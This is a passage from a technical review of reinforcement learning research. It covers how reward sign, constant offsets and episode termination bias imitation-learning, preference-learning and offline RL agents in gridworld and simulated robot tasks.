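where s_a is the absorbing state. This removes the bias because every episode now lasts forever, so a constant added to all rewards, including r(s_a), adds the same amount to every return. They tested the correction on two tasks in which a simulated robot arm had to reach a block or push one block next to another. With the positive reward, 600 human demonstrations and no correction, the agent failed completely. With the correction, it quickly learned to imitate the demonstrations.

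Jena, Agrawal and Sycara (2020), in *Addressing reward bias in Adversarial Imitation Learning with neutral reward functions*, call the two distortions survival bias and termination bias. They consider an ideal discriminator that gives a reward of R for the expert's action and 0 for any other. One step before the goal, the agent can finish for R, or it can alternate between wrong and right moves forever. Alternating gives a higher return when the discount factor γ exceeds 0.618, whatever the size of R, and at γ = 0.99 its return is almost 50R.

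They then trained agents in five small grid tasks. In the first two, reaching the goal is the only way to end an episode. In the other three, the agent can also end it by opening the wrong door, opening two doors in the wrong order, or touching lava. Their success rates, in per cent, were:

| Reward | Empty room | Key and door | One door of four | Two doors in order | Lava |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
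| Positive, learned | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Positive, constant | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Negative, learned | 100 | 100 | 93 | 83 | 85 |
| Negative, constant | 100 | 25 | 38 | 0 | 65 |
| Learned absorbing-state reward | 100 | 83 | 26 | 70 | 76 |
| Either sign, learned | 100 | 100 | 97 | 91 | 97 |

A constant negative reward contains no information about the task, but agents given one solved the empty room every time, because they could stop receiving negative reward only by reaching the goal. When the task was to open two doors in order, they failed every time, because opening the final door straight away ends the episode sooner.

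The absorbing-state correction did poorly when the agent had to pick one door of four. Jena and colleagues attribute this to using the same absorbing state for every kind of ending. At γ = 0.99, the formula multiplies the absorbing state's reward by 99, so it can outweigh the difference between opening the right door and a wrong one. The explanation is plausible, but the evidence is thin because they reimplemented the method with a different learning algorithm and trained only three agents per task.

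Their own solution, in the last row of the table, is log D − log(1 − D), which is positive when D is above 0.5 and negative when it is below. An ideal discriminator then gives −R for a wrong move, and looping never beats finishing. Kostrikov and colleagues had found that, with this formula, the discriminator easily recognizes the agent's clumsy actions early in training, so most rewards are negative and the agent learns to end episodes early. The formula also relies on D = 0.5 to mark the zero point. By the rank-swap formula, adding only 0.015R to every live step at γ = 0.99 would make the loop better again. A Bradley-Terry reward has no counterpart to D = 0.5, so allowing both signs doesn't prevent an added constant from changing which behaviour is best.

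The strongest evidence on the correction comes from *What Matters for Adversarial Imitation Learning?* (Orsini, Raichuk and colleagues, 2021), a much larger experiment that trained more than 500,000 agents while varying dozens of design choices at random. In five of its ten tasks, episodes vary in length and longer ones tend to be better, because an episode stops when the robot falls or drops the pen it is holding. The always-positive reward did much better than the alternatives on these tasks, but the absorbing-state correction removed this advantage. This suggests that much of the reward's apparent success at imitation came from always being positive.

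Al-Hafez, Tateo and colleagues (2023), in *LS-IQ*, found the same fault in IQ-Learn, a method that learns values from demonstrations without a separate reward model. IQ-Learn sets the value after termination to zero. *LS-IQ* replaces the zero with r_A/(1 − γ), where r_A is the highest possible reward if the expert reached the ending and the lowest if the agent did. If rewards run from −1 to 1 and γ is 0.99, an ending reached by the agent has a value of −100. They tested the change on a task in which a point must reach a green area and the episode terminates if it enters a red one. The corrected version reached the goal consistently, while IQ-Learn did not. Kostrikov and colleagues had found a closed formula of this kind less stable than bootstrapping, but they had to learn the absorbing state's reward, which *LS-IQ* fixes in advance. *RAPID* (2025) uses LS-IQ to train a drone to navigate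 by camera.

Giving rewards the right sign is not always enough to solve a task. *Coherent Soft Imitation Learning* (2023) reports that positive-only rewards were sufficient for hopper but not for the two-legged walker. Negative-only rewards were sufficient for a robot arm to lift an object but not to fit a nut onto a peg. An incentive to survive or finish quickly is enough for the easy tasks, but the harder ones also need a reward that distinguishes good steps from bad.

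Such easy successes make benchmark scores hard to interpret. *DERAIL* (2020) therefore includes two test tasks in which the agent can either move back and forth until time runs out or end the episode early. Every reward is +1 in one task and −1 in the other, so an algorithm with a fixed bias towards long or short episodes does well on one and badly on the other. *imitation* (2022), which describes a software library for imitation and reward learning, advises against evaluating on tasks with variable episode lengths. The library's documentation adds that termination conditions reveal a lot about the reward because they are designed by hand for each task.

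*Coherent Off-Policy Improvement of Large Behavior Models with Learned Rewards* (2026) warns that positive rewards can keep a robot from ever completing a manipulation task, and describes a remedy that subtracts the maximum reward so that every reward is negative. This is safe when success is the only way to end an episode. On a hopper dataset, where episodes end early only when the hopper falls, the same shift could make falling the best policy. If steady hopping averages 0.01 below the maximum reward, hopping forever has a discounted return of −1 after the shift at γ = 0.99, and an immediate fall is better unless its own reward is more than 1 below the maximum.

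## Do rewards learned from preferences make agents seek or avoid the end of an episode?

In adversarial imitation, researchers choose the sign of the reward when they choose its formula. Nobody chooses the sign when a reward model is fitted to comparisons of equal-length clips, so the agent could be biased toward either ending the episode or prolonging it. Knox and colleagues tested this most directly in their work on the optimal advantage, although they set out to explain why rewards fitted under the partial-return model work so well if people don't judge clips by adding up rewards.

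### What the fit learns if people judge decisions

In the regret preference model, raters prefer the segment whose decisions fall less far short of the best possible ones. When transitions are predictable and there is no discounting, the regret of a segment is

regret(σ) = V\*(s₀) − [R(σ) + V\*(s_n)]

Here R(σ) is the true partial return, s₀ and s_n are the first and last states, and V\* is the value of a state under the best policy. Regret is the return available at the start minus the sum of the reward collected along the way and the return still available at the end.

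Suppose an agent receives a reward of −1 at every step until it reaches a goal. One segment takes two steps towards the goal and another takes two steps away from it. Both have a partial return of −2, so the partial-return model predicts that raters will split evenly. The first segment has a regret of 0, while the second has a regret of 4 because the agent has wasted two steps and needs two more to undo them. At a temperature of 1, the regret model predicts that 98% of raters will prefer the first segment.

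When transitions involve chance, Knox and colleagues subtract the effect of luck. The regret of a single step is then −A\*(s, a), where A\* is the optimal advantage:

A\*(s, a) = Q\*(s, a) − V\*(s)

Q\*(s, a) is the expected return from taking action a in state s and acting optimally afterwards, and the advantage A\*(s, a) is Q\*(s, a) minus the highest Q\* of any action in s. The predicted probability of preferring one segment to another is the logistic function of the difference between their sums of A\*. This is the Bradley-Terry formula with A\* in place of the reward. Anyone who fits step rewards to such choices therefore estimates A\*, even if they call it a reward.

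Knox and colleagues found in 2022 that the regret model explained a set of human choices better than partial return did. They argue that the partial-return model is rarely accurate, because it holds only if people ignore how promising a clip's first and last states are, as well as any luck in between. They don't claim that regret describes everyone, and the instructions probably matter too. Christiano and colleagues told their contractors to judge only events they saw in the clip, and in Atari games to disregard how the agent had got into its situation, which pushes raters towards partial return. Under Yuan and colleagues' rule about a robot "about to fall", raters consider what would happen after the clip ends, as in the regret model.

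If the fit recovered A\* exactly, using it as a reward would leave the best policies the same as under the true reward, whatever the discount factor. The best action in every state has an advantage of zero and all other actions have negative advantages, so the highest possible return from any state is zero, and the agent gets it by always taking the best action. A\* is the true reward after potential shaping with Φ = V\*.

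Such a reward also makes learning easier, because each step's reward already shows whether the action was right. Knox and colleagues trained agents on 100 small grid tasks with Q-learning, a standard trial-and-error method. The agents learned faster from an advantage function fitted to 100,000 noiseless comparisons than from the true reward, and faster still from the exact advantage. The comparison somewhat favours the fitted functions, because the Q-learning settings were tuned on ten of them that were known to lead to optimal behaviour.

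Comparisons also leave an offset c undetermined when the fitted function is an advantage, so the best action's fitted advantage need not be zero. Shaping with V\* doesn't change how policies rank, so A\* + c has the same best policies as the true reward plus c. The offset is therefore as dangerous for a fitted advantage as for a fitted reward.

### Adding steps after the end to the comparisons

Knox and colleagues tested a partial remedy in 30 randomly generated gridworlds. The grids were 5 to 10 cells high and 3 to 15 cells wide, and every step had a penalty of 1. One cell ended the episode in success. In some grids, up to 30% of the cells ended it in failure, with penalties between 5 and 50, and other cells carried smaller bonuses or penalties. A program that judged by regret made all the comparisons. The fitted function was a table with one number for each state-action pair.

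Each segment had three steps, with a random start and random actions. In one condition, the researchers discarded any segment that ended the episode before its last step and drew another. In the other, they kept these segments and padded them to three steps with transitions from the absorbing state to itself.

The padding provides evidence about the offset. Suppose one segment has three live steps, while another reaches the goal on its first step and spends the other two in the absorbing state. If the agent took the best available action at every live step, both segments have zero regret and the program labels them a tie. If absorbing steps count as zero, an offset of c adds 3c to the first segment's total and c to the second's, so the fitted totals match the tie only if c is zero.

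The researchers then used each table in two ways. First, they had the agent take the action with the highest fitted advantage in each state. Second, they treated the table as a reward function and computed the best policy by value iteration, which calculates the value of every state using full knowledge of the task. The value-iteration policies performed poorly without padding and much better with it. The improvement was statistically significant at every training-set size except the smallest, 300 comparisons.

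The captions to both plots of this result in Knox and colleagues' paper almost certainly have the labels for the two kinds of agent swapped. They attribute the significant improvement to the agents that take the highest-valued action, but in the main text, Knox and colleagues write that padding had no noticeable effect on those agents. The appendix supports the main text. In it, they report that the policies that used the table as a reward did poorly without absorbing transitions, and that the other three conditions were more alike. The main text also fits the theory, because adding a constant to every action's value cannot change which action has the highest value.

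The averages understate how badly some policies failed. Scores run from 0 for random behaviour to 1 for optimal behaviour. The researchers raised any score below −1 to −1 because a policy that never finishes can score −1,000 or even −10,000, which would dominate the average.

Such policies may arise because training leaves the table centred on zero. On open floor, away from the goal's row and column, two of the four moves bring the agent closer to the goal and have an advantage of 0. The other two take it further away and have an advantage of −2, so the average is −1. Centring the table raises every entry by 1, so a step forward followed by a step back totals 0 instead of −2. Cells with large penalties lower the average further, and centring then raises the other entries by more than 1. Pacing back and forth then has a positive total, so the agent never finishes. This explanation assumes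 that the entries start near zero and that training doesn't shift their average, which the Adam optimiser used here doesn't guarantee.

Padding moved the highest value in each state closer to zero, and more so with larger training sets, but the value didn't reach zero. Even a small remainder can matter in these gridworlds. Entering a bonus cell adds 1 to the reward and the step subtracts 1, so an agent that moves between two neighbouring bonus cells has a true reward of exactly zero per step. If the fitted values of those moves are 0.01 too high, moving between them forever is worth 10 at the discount factor of 0.999, while finishing with no errors along the way is worth 0.

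Subtracting each state's highest value from all the values in that state would also force the condition. The researchers tried this in 90 small gridworlds, and it removed any difference between the two ways of using the table. But they advise against it because, if the raters had judged by partial return, the subtraction would erase real differences in reward between states and could change which policy is best.

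### The best loop

Some differences between the two uses of the table remained when its highest values were near zero. Knox and colleagues explain them by applying the loop rule from the previous section to the fitted reward. Whether the resulting bias hurts depends on the task:

| Best loop under the fitted reward | True task is best ended | True task is best continued |
|---|---|---|
| Positive, so the agent keeps going | Hurts or makes no difference | Helps or makes no difference |
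| Negative, so the agent ends the episode | Helps or makes no difference | Hurts or makes no difference |

The comparison is with an agent that takes the highest-valued action. (In the corresponding table in the original, the two task columns are the other way round, which contradicts the reasoning beside it and looks like another slip.)

Treating an advantage as a reward can help when the fitted table of advantages contains errors. The highest-valued actions in two neighbouring cells may each lead to the other cell, so an agent that always takes them will step back and forth forever. If the loop's total is negative, an agent that maximizes the sum of the values will leave, which is the right thing to do when the task should end.

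The researchers tested the rule on 90 gridworlds of 3 to 10 cells. In 60 of them the best policy ends the episode, and in the other 30 each ordinary step earns 1 and the best policy never ends it. They fitted tables to 10, 100 or 1,000 comparisons of one-step or two-step segments, with and without noise in the choices, making 1,080 runs in total. The two uses of the table performed differently in 75 runs, and the rule correctly predicted which did better in 73 of them. In the two exceptions, both policies were close to optimal and their scores differed by less than 0.1.

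This is strong but narrow support for the rule. There was no difference in 93% of the runs, so the sign of the best loop predicts the direction of a difference much better than whether one will occur. The tasks were also tiny, and nearly all the variation came from how the researchers built them.

Knox and colleagues write that nobody has yet worked out what determines the best loop's total. The definition of regret provides part of the answer. A loop ends in the state where it began, so in an undiscounted task with deterministic transitions the V\* terms cancel, and the exact advantages around the loop sum to its true reward. An offset of c adds c for every step. In a task where every step has a reward of -1, the offset must exceed 1 before any loop becomes positive, while a loop between two bonus cells needs only an offset above zero. The rest of the answer is errors in individual table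 entries. Since the rule depends on the best of many loops, it favours loops whose steps happen to have overestimated values, which should make the agent more likely to avoid ending the episode.

Designers therefore can't count on the bias to suit their task. In the published version, Knox and colleagues describe padding as an uncommon modification that the partial-return model needs when episodes vary in length. They warn that even with padding, "arbitrary bias to seek or avoid termination is frequently introduced". In their conference slides, they call padding an "ameliorative tactic".

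### How researchers kept endings out of the problem

Most work on learning from preferences avoided this problem by making all episodes the same length. Christiano and colleagues kept their simulations running after a robot fell. A lost Atari game has to restart, so they still reset the game but did not tell the agent that it had lost a life or that an episode had ended. All its play therefore formed one continuous episode. When a program supplied the labels, they replaced each ending with a penalty in every game except Pong, and the agent had to learn that penalty from the comparisons.

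The offset is harmless if a new game follows a lost one within the same episode, because the value after a loss is then the value of a new game instead of zero. It changes that value and the value of playing on by the same amount. Clips can also include the loss and the restart, so raters can judge them like anything else. Christiano and colleagues shifted their rewards to an average of zero, which didn't change which behaviour was best in this setup.

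Knox and colleagues suspect that the convention of fixed-length episodes became common partly because the partial-return model performs poorly without it. Christiano and colleagues instead said they fixed the length to keep the agent from learning about the task from episode endings.

The developers of the *imitation* library share that concern. They benchmark on versions of hopper, walker and the four-legged ant that keep running when the robot falls. Their documentation carries the warning "Variable Horizon Environments Considered Harmful", and by default the software stops with an error when a user tries to learn from preference comparisons in a task whose episodes vary in length. Users can turn this check off, which the developers consider acceptable for studying the bias itself, for testing software, and for tasks where the ending reveals little about what the agent must learn, such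 as solving a Rubik's cube with a robot whose episode ends if it falls.

In CartPole the episode ends when a pole falls over, and in MountainCar it ends when a car reaches the top of a hill. A learner can solve either task if it gets just the sign of the reward right. A positive reward on every step teaches it to keep the pole up, and a negative one teaches it to drive the car to the top. Comparisons between segments of equal length don't determine this sign. A preference-based learner could therefore solve or fail one of these tasks because of its random starting weights, and neither result would be good evidence of how well it had learned from the comparisons.

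Kostrikov and colleagues introduced a learned reward for the absorbing state, which removes the bias built into particular algorithms. The developers don't regard this as a full solution, because all the algorithms can still exploit the information in an episode's ending. Their objection is about fair evaluation. Someone who wants a working robot may welcome a hint from the termination rule, provided the reward has the right sign for the agent to use it.

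### From gridworlds to recorded robots

Knox and colleagues used value iteration, rather than offline deep reinforcement learning, to find the policies in their experiments. With a complete model of each gridworld, value iteration finds the best policy under the fitted reward, even if that policy moves back and forth forever. An offline algorithm has only the recorded transitions, estimates values with a neural network, and usually avoids actions that are rare in the data, so it may never find such a loop. The experiments are therefore good evidence of which behaviour is optimal under the fitted reward, but weak evidence of how often an offline algorithm would adopt it.

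The loop rule also has to be adapted, because a hopping robot never returns to exactly the same joint angles and velocities. For tasks with random transitions, Knox and colleagues replace the best loop with the highest average reward per step that any policy can sustain. On hopper this would be the average relabelled reward of the best steady gait. An undiscounted agent should keep hopping if this average is positive and fall if it is negative. With discounting, this rule is only approximate, and the rank-swap formula gives the exact comparison. A gait with a slightly negative average can still be worth sustaining if the steps that lead to a fall have much lower rewards.

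The gridworlds probably make the offset look less important than it can be. A step away from the goal has an advantage of −2 there, so an offset of 0.06 would rarely matter. With human raters and 100-step segments, the same offset can exceed the whole difference in reward per step between good and bad behaviour.

It is also unclear whether padding would work with human raters. In the experiments, the program's formula gave the absorbing state zero regret. A person would have to compare a robot falling after 60 steps, followed by 40 steps of nothing, with 100 steps of clumsy hopping. If the rater prefers the hopping only because they dislike the fall, the model could fit that choice by lowering the reward of falling or by raising the reward of every live step. Clips that end in success would help distinguish these two cases, but hopper and walker2d recordings have none, because their episodes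 end early only in a fall.

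## What does the constant do to bootstrapped value estimates?

The offset enters every bootstrapped target along with the reward:

r + c + γ(1 − d)V(s′)

Let D(s) be the amount by which the offset shifts the value of state s. On the last step before termination, d is 1 and the shift is just c. One step earlier, the target contains another c plus the discounted shift of the next state, which makes c + γc. A state n steps before the end has a shift of

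D = c(1 + γ + … + γ^(n−1)) = c(1 − γⁿ)/(1 − γ)

If the episode never ends, the shift is c/(1 − γ) in every state. For an offset of 0.5 and γ = 0.99, the shifts are:

| Steps until termination | Shift in value | Extra shift from lasting one more step |
|---|---:|---:|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.50 |
| 10 | 4.8 | 0.45 |
| 100 | 31.7 | 0.18 |
| 300 | 47.5 | 0.02 |
| Never ends | 50 | 0 |

In a task that never ends, the constant c shifts every value by the same amount, so the shift cancels when the algorithm compares actions. Hopper episodes end when the robot falls, so the value network (the neural network that stores the value estimates) has to shift the value by less than 5 for a robot about to fall and by almost 50 for one in a steady gait. It must therefore learn how long the episode will last, which the raters did not judge. When that length is random, the shift is c times the expected discounted length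 of the rest of the episode. This expected length depends on the policy, so the network has to learn it again whenever the policy changes.

The time signal can easily be larger than the signal from the raters. In the earlier hopping example, the raters' choices imply that hopping earns 0.022 more per step than stumbling, so hopping forever is worth only 2.2 more than stumbling forever. An offset of 0.06, which is within the range of PyTorch's random starting bias, raises values by between 0.06 just before a fall and 6 in a gait that never ends. An offset of −0.06 lowers them by the same amounts, so the states just before a fall lose the least.

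### False endings and missing next states

The size of the shift depends on the termination flags, so a wrong flag causes a larger error when the offset is large. If the dataset marks a time-out at step 1,000 of a steady gait as a termination, an offset of 0.5 shifts the last target by 0.5 instead of 50.

The robot's state at step 1,000 usually looks much like its state at step 400 or 700, where the flag is 0, so similar states get conflicting updates. *Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning* explains that such updates pull the estimate towards an average. In its example, an agent in a small grid gets a reward of 50 for reaching a goal, loses 1 per move and runs out of time after three moves. The cell next to the goal is worth 49. In a cell one move further away, a third of the updates treat the time-out as a real ending, and the estimate settles at about 31 instead of 47.5.

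Benchmark tasks have longer time limits, which makes the error smaller. If one step in 1,000 is falsely flagged as terminal and the network can't distinguish those steps from the others, an offset of 0.5 shifts the value of an endless gait by 0.5/(1 − 0.999γ). At γ = 0.99, the shift is 45.5 instead of 50. A robot that will fall in 240 steps would get the same shift. At γ = 0.999, the shift is 250 instead of 500.

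On halfcheetah, the time limit cuts every episode at the same step, so false terminal flags lower all the values by similar amounts and should do little harm. On hopper, only robots that stay up for 1,000 steps reach the limit, so false flags mark the end of the best recordings as if the robot had fallen. A positive offset makes this error lower the values of surviving robots more, while a negative offset makes reaching the limit look like a way to avoid further penalties.

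False flags can seriously harm learning even without an added offset. In *Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning*, an agent that bootstrapped through time-outs learned from episodes of a few hundred steps to hop for at least a million steps, and clearly outperformed one that treated time-outs as endings. In another experiment, closer to offline learning, an agent learned from a store of its own past experience in a grid with a reward of −1 per step and a limit of 200 steps. Learning deteriorated quickly as the store grew when the flags were false, but the store's size made almost no difference when they were correct. The paper's explanation is that the frequency of time-outs depends on the agent's behaviour, so flags from old behaviour are misleading once the agent has changed. This would also apply to a fixed dataset, which consists entirely of old behaviour.

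Even with a correct flag, the target can be wrong if the next state is wrong. Dataset files often store one state per row, and the software takes the state in the following row as s′. After the last step of an episode, that row is the start of another episode. This does no harm at a real termination, because d = 1 removes V(s′) from the target. At a time-out, d = 0, so the target includes the value of the other episode's starting state. On halfcheetah, the offset's share of that value is still right, because the shift is the same in every state. On hopper it can be wrong, because a robot at the start may be closer to or further from a fall than the robot whose recording stopped.

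Setting d = 1 keeps the wrong state out of the target but creates a false ending. Another option is to drop the transition. *Continuous Doubly Constrained Batch Reinforcement Learning* (2021) did this using the time-out flag in the D4RL datasets, and its transition counts show how the recorded episodes ended. Fu, Nachum and colleagues (2020), in *D4RL*, list each of these datasets at a million steps:

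| Dataset, first version | Transitions kept | Transitions dropped |
|---|---:|---:|
| Halfcheetah medium | 998,999 | 1,001 |
| Walker2d medium | 999,874 | 126 |
| Hopper medium | 999,981 | 19 |
| Hopper random | 999,999 | 1 |

Halfcheetah episodes all last 1,000 steps, so a million steps should contain 1,000 time-outs. The count fits if the software also dropped the last row of the file, which has no next state. By the same reasoning, hopper medium contains about 18 time-outs, so full-length episodes make up only about 18,000 of its million steps, and nearly all the other episodes must have ended in a fall. Walker2d medium likewise contains about 125 full-length episodes, or an eighth of the data. Later versions of the datasets may differ.

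Dropping so few transitions costs almost no data, but the last state of each cut episode no longer has a target of its own. In a table of values it would keep its starting value, usually zero, and the step before would bootstrap from that zero as if the episode had ended there. A network can fill the gap from similar states, so the harm should be small. (Dropping the real terminations would be much worse, because their targets are the only ones that tie the values to zero.)

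### Learning a large common shift

In a task that never ends, the offset doesn't change which policy is best, but it can make the values harder to learn. *Reward Centering* (Naik, Wan and colleagues, 2024) splits a state's value into the policy's average reward per step divided by 1 − γ, which is the same in every state, and a remainder that differs between states.

In their example, a policy cycles through three states and earns 3 on one step and 0 on the other two, so the average reward is 1. At γ = 0.99 the values of the states are 101.01, 98.99 and 99.99. These values share a common part of 100, and only the differences from it (1.01, −1.01 and −0.01) help the agent choose between states. A 1% error in a value is about as large as the largest of these differences. Adding 1 to every reward would double the common part to 200 and leave the differences unchanged.

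Reward centring subtracts an estimate of the average reward from every reward. Naik and colleagues tested it on a queueing task in which an agent accepts or rejects jobs that pay 1, 2, 4 or 8. At γ = 0.99, the learned values had a magnitude of 268 without centring and 0.42 with it. At γ = 0.999, the figures were 1,434 and 0.51. Adding a constant between −8 and 8 to all the rewards substantially changed the learning curves of ordinary Q-learning but left those of the centred version much the same.

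Wan, Korenkevych and Zhu (2025), in *An Empirical Study of Deep Reinforcement Learning in Continuing Tasks*, repeated the test on simulated robots. They converted hopper, walker2d and other tasks so that a fall costs 10 and returns the robot to its starting position, but the rewards after the fall still count. An offset therefore can't change which behaviour is best. They added 100 to every reward during training and subtracted it again when scoring. The table gives the resulting change in performance for four standard algorithms, in per cent, where −100 means that the trained policy did no better than random actions:

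| Task | DDPG | TD3 | SAC | PPO |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Halfcheetah | −93 | −96 | −55 | −70 |
| Hopper | −54 | −70 | −21 | −28 |
| Walker2d | −50 | −69 | −44 | −44 |
| Humanoid | −106 | −132 | −114 | −46 |

Subtracting 100 from every reward had similar effects, and reward centring removed the harm. The offset of 100 was about 25 times the trained hoppers' usual reward of about 4 per step. With relabelled rewards, even an offset of 0.5 is about 23 times the difference of 0.022 per step in the hopping example.

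Centring also helped when there was no added offset. Across 15 robot tasks, the average improvement ranged from 9% for PPO to 158% for SAC. SAC's average comes almost entirely from one swimming task, and is 7% without that task.

In all these experiments, the agents kept collecting new experience as they learned. Naik and colleagues expect offline algorithms to benefit too but haven't shown it, and Wan and colleagues leave offline learning to future work.

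Centring needs the average reward of the policy being learned, which is harder to estimate from a fixed dataset because the recorded rewards come from other policies. In one test in *Reward Centering*, the policy of interest earned 0.25 per step but the policy that collected the data earned about 0.5, so a running average of the observed rewards settled near 0.5. Subtracting 0.5 leaves a common shift of −25 in the values at γ = 0.99, as far from zero as the +25 without centring. Naik and colleagues therefore update their estimate of the average using the gap between each bootstrapped target and the current value. If the targets tend to exceed the values, the estimated average rises. This brought the estimate much closer to 0.25.

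They also warn that centring doesn't apply directly to episodic tasks. Suppose an agent gets −1 per step until it reaches a goal, so the best policy takes the shortest route. Centring subtracts the average reward of −1, which makes every reward zero and wandering forever as good as reaching the goal. Centring can therefore introduce a harmful offset of its own when episodes end, since the average reward doesn't measure what ending is worth.

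### A shift as a different starting point

A new value network outputs numbers close to zero. Adding 8 to every reward in a task that never ends raises the correct values by 800 at γ = 0.99, so the network's estimates start 800 lower relative to them. Sun and colleagues argue that an offset is therefore equivalent to changing the initial value estimates, and that a positive offset amounts to a pessimistic start.

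Wiewiora (2003), in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, proved the underlying result for tables of values. One learner receives an extra reward of γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) at each step, and another receives none but starts with values that are higher by Φ(s). Given the same experience, both make the same updates and rank the actions in each state the same way. If Φ is −c/(1 − γ) everywhere, the extra reward is c at every step, so an offset of c has the same effect as lowering all the initial values by c/(1 − γ).

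A positive offset could help offline algorithms whose value estimates start near zero. Training raises the values of recorded actions towards their higher targets, while the values of actions missing from the data may stay near zero. A policy that picks the highest-valued action will then keep to recorded actions. With a negative offset, the values of recorded actions fall, and missing actions that stay near zero have the highest estimates.

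The shift produces pessimism only if the values of missing actions stay near zero. Sun and colleagues assume this for actions very different from the data. But a network can raise all its outputs through its output bias, which would lift the values of missing actions along with recorded ones and cancel the pessimism. Naik and colleagues note that such a bias generally does not settle at the common shift. The amount of pessimism probably depends on the network and on how far the missing actions are from the data.

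The low initial estimates also take time to correct, even for recorded actions. Many algorithms take V(s′) from a slowly updated copy of the value network. In three of the algorithms that Wan and colleagues tested, each update moves the copy 0.5% of the way towards the current network. At γ = 0.99, even a network that fitted every target perfectly would need about 20,000 updates to cover 63% of the distance to the new values, and about 92,000 to cover 99%.

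Sun and colleagues tested positive and negative offsets with CQL and with Batch-Constrained Q-learning (BCQ), which is limited to actions similar to those in the data. They ran each setting ten times on fixed datasets of 10,000 transitions. With BCQ alone, performance dropped during training, and a positive offset reduced this drop and raised the best score. Positive offsets also improved CQL, and negative ones made learning worse in every experiment.

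The experiments used an offset of +8 in most tasks. With CQL on hopper medium, +1 worked better than +8, and larger offsets hindered learning. On walker medium, +50 worked better than +8. BCQ improved with all three offsets tested (+8, +20 and +50). The description of these experiments doesn't give the size of the negative offset. Because the positive offset for some tasks was chosen after comparing results, the reported gains are probably somewhat larger than a user would get from a constant fixed in advance.

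### How much of the gain is a bonus for staying alive?

The tasks that Sun and colleagues name in these offline experiments are all versions of hopper or walker, where a fall ends the episode. Their proof that an offset leaves the best policy unchanged doesn't cover such tasks. In an episode that can end, an offset does more than change the starting point. To separate the two effects, subtract the common shift from every value estimate:

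W(s) = V(s) − c/(1 − γ)

On an ordinary step, the target for W is r + γW(s′), exactly as if nobody had added an offset. The only difference is that W starts c/(1 − γ) lower. On a step that ends the episode, the target for V is r + c, so the target for W is

r + c − c/(1 − γ) = r − γc/(1 − γ)

A positive offset therefore lowers the starting point of the value estimates and penalizes ending the episode. The effect of the low start fades during training, at least for recorded actions, but the penalty remains because it is part of the target for every termination.

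At γ = 0.99, the penalty is 99 for an offset of 1, 792 for an offset of 8 and 4,950 for an offset of 50. In the experiments of Wan and colleagues, the best hoppers received a reward of about 4 per step and the best walkers nearly 6, so the discounted return of running forever is roughly 400 for hopper and 600 for walker. The penalty for one fall is therefore about twice the hopper's return at an offset of 8, and about eight times the walker's at an offset of 50.

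Both effects predict the reported pattern. A positive offset could help by steering the policy away from unfamiliar actions or by strengthening its incentive not to fall, and avoiding unfamiliar actions also prevents falls. A negative offset makes unfamiliar actions look attractive and also rewards falling. If the hopper data resembled the first version of hopper medium, almost every recorded episode ended in a fall, so the penalty for falling affected nearly all of them. An incentive to stay up can raise hopper scores a great deal by itself. Kostrikov and colleagues found that a constant positive reward took their agent to a third of the expert's return.

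The range of useful offsets doesn't show which explanation is right either. Large offsets hindered CQL on hopper medium, perhaps because the algorithm became too cautious about new actions. But a very heavy penalty for falling can also make standing still look almost as good as hopping, and a large common shift can obscure the differences between actions.

The online experiments of Wan and colleagues have no survival bonus, because a fall doesn't end the stream of rewards. Adding 100 to the rewards made performance on hopper and walker2d much worse, which fits the view that the bonus contributed to the offline gains. This evidence is weak, because their offset was larger and pessimism that helps an offline algorithm may stop an online agent from exploring. Their results also don't fully support the explanation based on starting points, since subtracting 100 should have encouraged exploration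 but was about as harmful.

Sun and colleagues found that small negative offsets help agents that can still explore. Subtracting 0.5 from every reward improved a standard algorithm on MountainCar and on four grid navigation tasks. Episodes in these tasks end when the agent reaches the goal, so a negative offset also strengthens the incentive to finish quickly. This confound is less serious here because finishing quickly was already the best policy before the change.

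Two experiments would separate the survival bonus from the effect of the starting point offline. Halfcheetah episodes never end in a fall, so with correct termination flags an offset can change only the starting point. On hopper, researchers could add c to every reward and use r + c/(1 − γ) as the target at each fall. This would cancel the survival bonus exactly, so any remaining gain must come from the starting point. Until someone runs such a test, the results of Sun and colleagues are good evidence that positive offsets can improve scores on hopper and walker, but not that they do so through pessimism alone.

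Their constants also don't carry over to relabelled datasets, because the constants were added to the benchmarks' own rewards. An offset of 8 is twice what a good hopper earns per step under the true reward, but over 360 times the per-step difference of 0.022 that the raters' choices imply in the hopping example.

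## Why does the scale matter if it leaves the best policy unchanged?

Multiplying every reward by a positive factor k doesn't change how policies rank. But offline algorithms don't simply look for the policy with the highest estimated return. Because they are pessimistic about actions missing from the data, they give up some estimated return to stay close to the recorded behaviour. In simplified form, they maximize

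J − αD

where J is a policy's estimated return, D measures how far its choices of action depart from the data, and α is a coefficient that the researchers choose. D depends only on how often the policy takes each action, so multiplying the rewards by k changes J alone:

kJ − αD = k(J − (α/k)D)

The k outside the brackets doesn't affect which policy is best, so multiplying the rewards by k has the same effect as dividing α by k. Suppose that copying the data gives a return of 10, while a better policy has a return of 12 and D = 1. At α = 1, the better policy scores 11 and copying scores 10. If all rewards are divided by ten, the better policy scores 0.2 and copying scores 1.

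The coefficient α therefore has units of return per unit of D and sets how much return the algorithm will give up to reduce D by one unit. *Fast Rates for Offline Q-Learning with KL Regularization* (2026) points out that changing the strength of such a penalty changes the learning objective. As the penalty grows, the best policy approaches the reference policy that the algorithm has to stay near, and the data may no longer be needed.

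Sun and colleagues treat a change in the reward scale as a change in the learning rate, which sets the size of each update, and they keep the scale fixed in their experiments. This is right for an algorithm that only maximizes value, because doubling the rewards and halving the learning rate gives the same policy updates. An offline objective has a second term, and changing the reward scale changes the balance between the two terms. Adjusting the learning rate cannot restore that balance because it multiplies both terms.

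### Implicit Q-Learning

Kostrikov, Nair and Levine (2021), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning with Implicit Q-Learning*, designed IQL so that it never has to estimate the value of an action outside the data. One network, Q(s, a), estimates the return after taking action a in state s. Another, V(s), estimates what the better recorded actions in that state are worth. IQL fits V to Q with a squared error that counts more when Q is above V than when it is below, and fits Q to the bootstrapped target r + γV(s′). The policy then learns to imitate the recorded actions, but gives some of them more weight than others. It maximizes

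E[exp(β(Q(s, a) − V(s))) · log π(a | s)]

where π(a | s) is the probability that the policy takes action a, and the average runs over the recorded transitions. The difference Q − V is the advantage A. At β = 0 every recorded action has a weight of 1, which is plain imitation. A large β makes the policy copy only the best actions.

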